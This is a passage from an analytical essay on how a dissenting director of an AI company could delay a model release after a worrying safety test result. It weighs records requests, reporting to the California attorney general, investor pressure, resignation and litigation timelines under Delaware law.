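The director now asks her lawyer whether a court could stop the release. The Court of Chancery can act quickly. In the CBS case, Bouchard took about two hours after the company sued to schedule a hearing. He held it two days later and ruled the next day. But this director received proper notice and the test report, and then lost a vote, so she has few grounds to sue. If the founder had held the vote on day 3 with two hours' notice, she could challenge it, but he could still release the model without a vote.

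She has a better case to take to a regulator, because releasing the model without the second test would break the company's published promise and probably SB 53. On day 8 she sends the California attorney general the relevant page of the framework and a summary of the result. If the founder finds out, he can remove her the same day, and he might also rewrite the framework before the launch. The attorney general is unlikely to stop the release within six days, but would have the evidence for a later penalty case.

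Mellado's experience suggests asking for records before contacting a regulator. Ten days before his formal demand, he offered Florida's health-care agency evidence of false billing. When he sued for the records, he refused to answer questions about the investigation, saying the agency had told him not to. His side also told the court that he had no relevant communications with the agency, but at trial the company produced his letter to it. As a remedy, Magistrate David made him prove that his main purpose was proper, when normally the company would have had to prove that it wasn't. He succeeded, but his wish to help the investigators was one reason David rejected most of his requests for emails.

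A director who asks for the records on day 1, before contacting any agency, is harder to accuse of wanting them for someone else. If she later sues for the records, she should not hide her report to the attorney general.

#### Days 10 to 14: consider resigning

If the director resigned, the public might never learn why, and she would lose access to later test results. She therefore stays and asks management what would lead it to withdraw the model after launch.

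The founder may remove her anyway. If he had done so on day 2, she would have had only one line from a product report. By day 10, the other directors have heard her evidence, the company has her dissent, and the attorney general has her report.

### A director elected by preferred stock

Now suppose a venture fund owns most of the company's Series B preferred stock, and the charter lets that class elect this director. She still loses the board vote by seven to two. But the founder cannot remove her without cause, so he has to deal with her requests for the full 14 days.

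She can also inform the fund on day 1, if its agreement with the company allows this and it has no stake in a rival. The fund can call the founder on day 2. If he needs its money for the next funding round, he may agree to the second test before the board meets.

The director should give the fund the evidence and her proposal, and let it decide what to do with its money. She should not approach other investors. Shocking's outside lawyer had urged Michael not to talk separately with the company's strategic investors, and Noble later found Michael disloyal for trying to discourage one from investing.

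The founder can call the fund too, and argue that a delay would reduce the value of its stake. If the fund sides with the founder, it can replace the director. Shocking's founder threatened to contact the individual investors in Michael's hedge fund.

The founder could also give the release decision to a committee that excludes her. ACPDO's board formed a litigation committee of three other directors on the day the company answered Mellado's demand. A new committee could keep its own lawyers' advice from her, which is another reason to ask for the company's existing legal advice on day 1.

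Unlike the director, the fund can sue on the company's behalf as a stockholder. In the Morgans Hotel Group dispute, the court let Jason Kalisman's investment firm, OTK, join his suit three days after he filed it, according to Potter Anderson's *OTK Associates, LLC v. Robert Friedman, et al*. Five days later, before any hearing, Morgans voluntarily postponed the share offering he was trying to stop. Stockholders later elected all of OTK's candidates to the Morgans board, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton discusses Delaware Court of Chancery Guidance* (2013) reports. The fund's suit might similarly persuade this founder to wait, but he has less to fear from it because he can outvote any board candidates the fund proposes with his 70% of the votes.

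The table shows which steps could delay the release and where the fund's support changes the answer.

| Step | Could it delay the release? | What changes with a preferred-stock seat |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting records | Not by itself, but the proposal depends on it | The founder cannot end the request by removing her without cause |
| Proposing a second test | Yes, if the founder agrees | The fund can press him to agree |
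| Voting no and filing a dissent | No, it only creates a record | Nothing |
| Informing the investor | Yes, if the founder needs its money | An independent director has no such investor |
| Reporting to the attorney general | Possibly, but probably not in time | Nothing |
| Suing over a defective vote | Only if the release needs a valid vote or the founder chooses to wait | The fund can join the suit |
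| Resigning | Very unlikely | The fund can choose a successor |

### Why an inspection suit would come too late

If the founder refuses to hand over the test report, either director could sue for it, but the court would almost certainly rule after the release. Delaware Litigation's *Recent Chancery Ruling Underscores Basics of Stockholder Right to Demand Corporate Records* (2022) says that inspection suits should go to trial within 90 days. Lawyers often ask for a trial 60 to 90 days after filing, according to Mondaq's *An Updated Primer on Delaware Books and Records Demands*. If a director sued on day 4 and got a trial in 60 days, the trial would be on day 64, seven weeks after the release.

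She might not be able to sue on day 4. According to Mondaq, the five-business-day wait applies to directors as well as stockholders. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, mentions only stockholders, but a dispute over this could use up more of the two weeks.

The table compares the time from filing to a ruling in five disputes. Only the CBS ruling came within 14 days, and the court denied that request.

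| Dispute | What the plaintiffs wanted | Days to ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS | To stop the controller changing the board or its rules | 3 | Refused |
| ACPDO share issue | To pause the issue | 16 | Minority stockholders got until July 14 to decide whether to buy |
| Morgans | To block a deal approved at a badly noticed meeting | 43 | Granted until the board held a proper meeting |
| ACPDO records | To inspect records | 111 | Magistrate recommended granting part of the request |
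| Papa John's records | To inspect records | 173 | Granted in part |

Even after a ruling in an inspection case, either side can ask a judge to review a magistrate's report afresh, and an appeal can take another six to twelve months, according to Mondaq. The court is also busy, with inspection suits making up as much as 15% of its work in recent years, according to *Litigation Over Books & Records Demands Jamming Delaware Chancery* (2024). A suit filed now is therefore more likely to help the director with the company's next model than with this one.

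### The same steps in the wrong order

#### Resigning on day 1

A director who resigns on day 1 has not seen the report, so she cannot tell her colleagues that the model succeeded in 13 of 50 break-ins or propose a longer test. The founder still has a majority of the board's votes and can fill an independent director's seat within a day or so. If the fund's director resigns, the fund can choose a successor, but that person would have only days before the launch to learn about the dispute.

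A director who wants to signal alarm early could instead give notice of a resignation that takes effect on day 15. She would keep her seat until after the launch, but if she is an independent director, the notice may prompt the founder to remove her immediately.

#### Leaking on day 3

Giving the 26% figure to a newspaper on day 3 might delay the release, because customers or officials could demand an explanation. But the director would have a weak defense against a claim of disloyalty. The company still has 11 days to repeat the test, so it has not yet broken its promise, and she has not taken the evidence to the board or the attorney general.

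The founder could remove an independent director on the day of the leak and ask a court to stop further disclosures. The fund's director would probably have given him cause to remove her by leaking, and the fund might prefer to replace her first. The founder could also refuse to hand over the full report, citing the leak as evidence that she would misuse it. The other directors might then spend the next meeting discussing the leak instead of the test.

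#### Threatening to sue before asking for documents

If the director's first step is a letter from her lawyer threatening to sue over the release, the founder can have the company's lawyers treat her as an opponent and withhold their later advice about the release. In the Morgans case, Laster let the company withhold advice only from the day of the disputed vote onward.

If this director asks for documents on day 1 and the conflict becomes open on day 6, she has a strong claim to any advice the company's lawyers give in between, such as a memo on whether releasing the model without a second test would break SB 53. If she instead threatens to sue on day 1 and the lawyers write the memo on day 4, the company can probably keep it from her.
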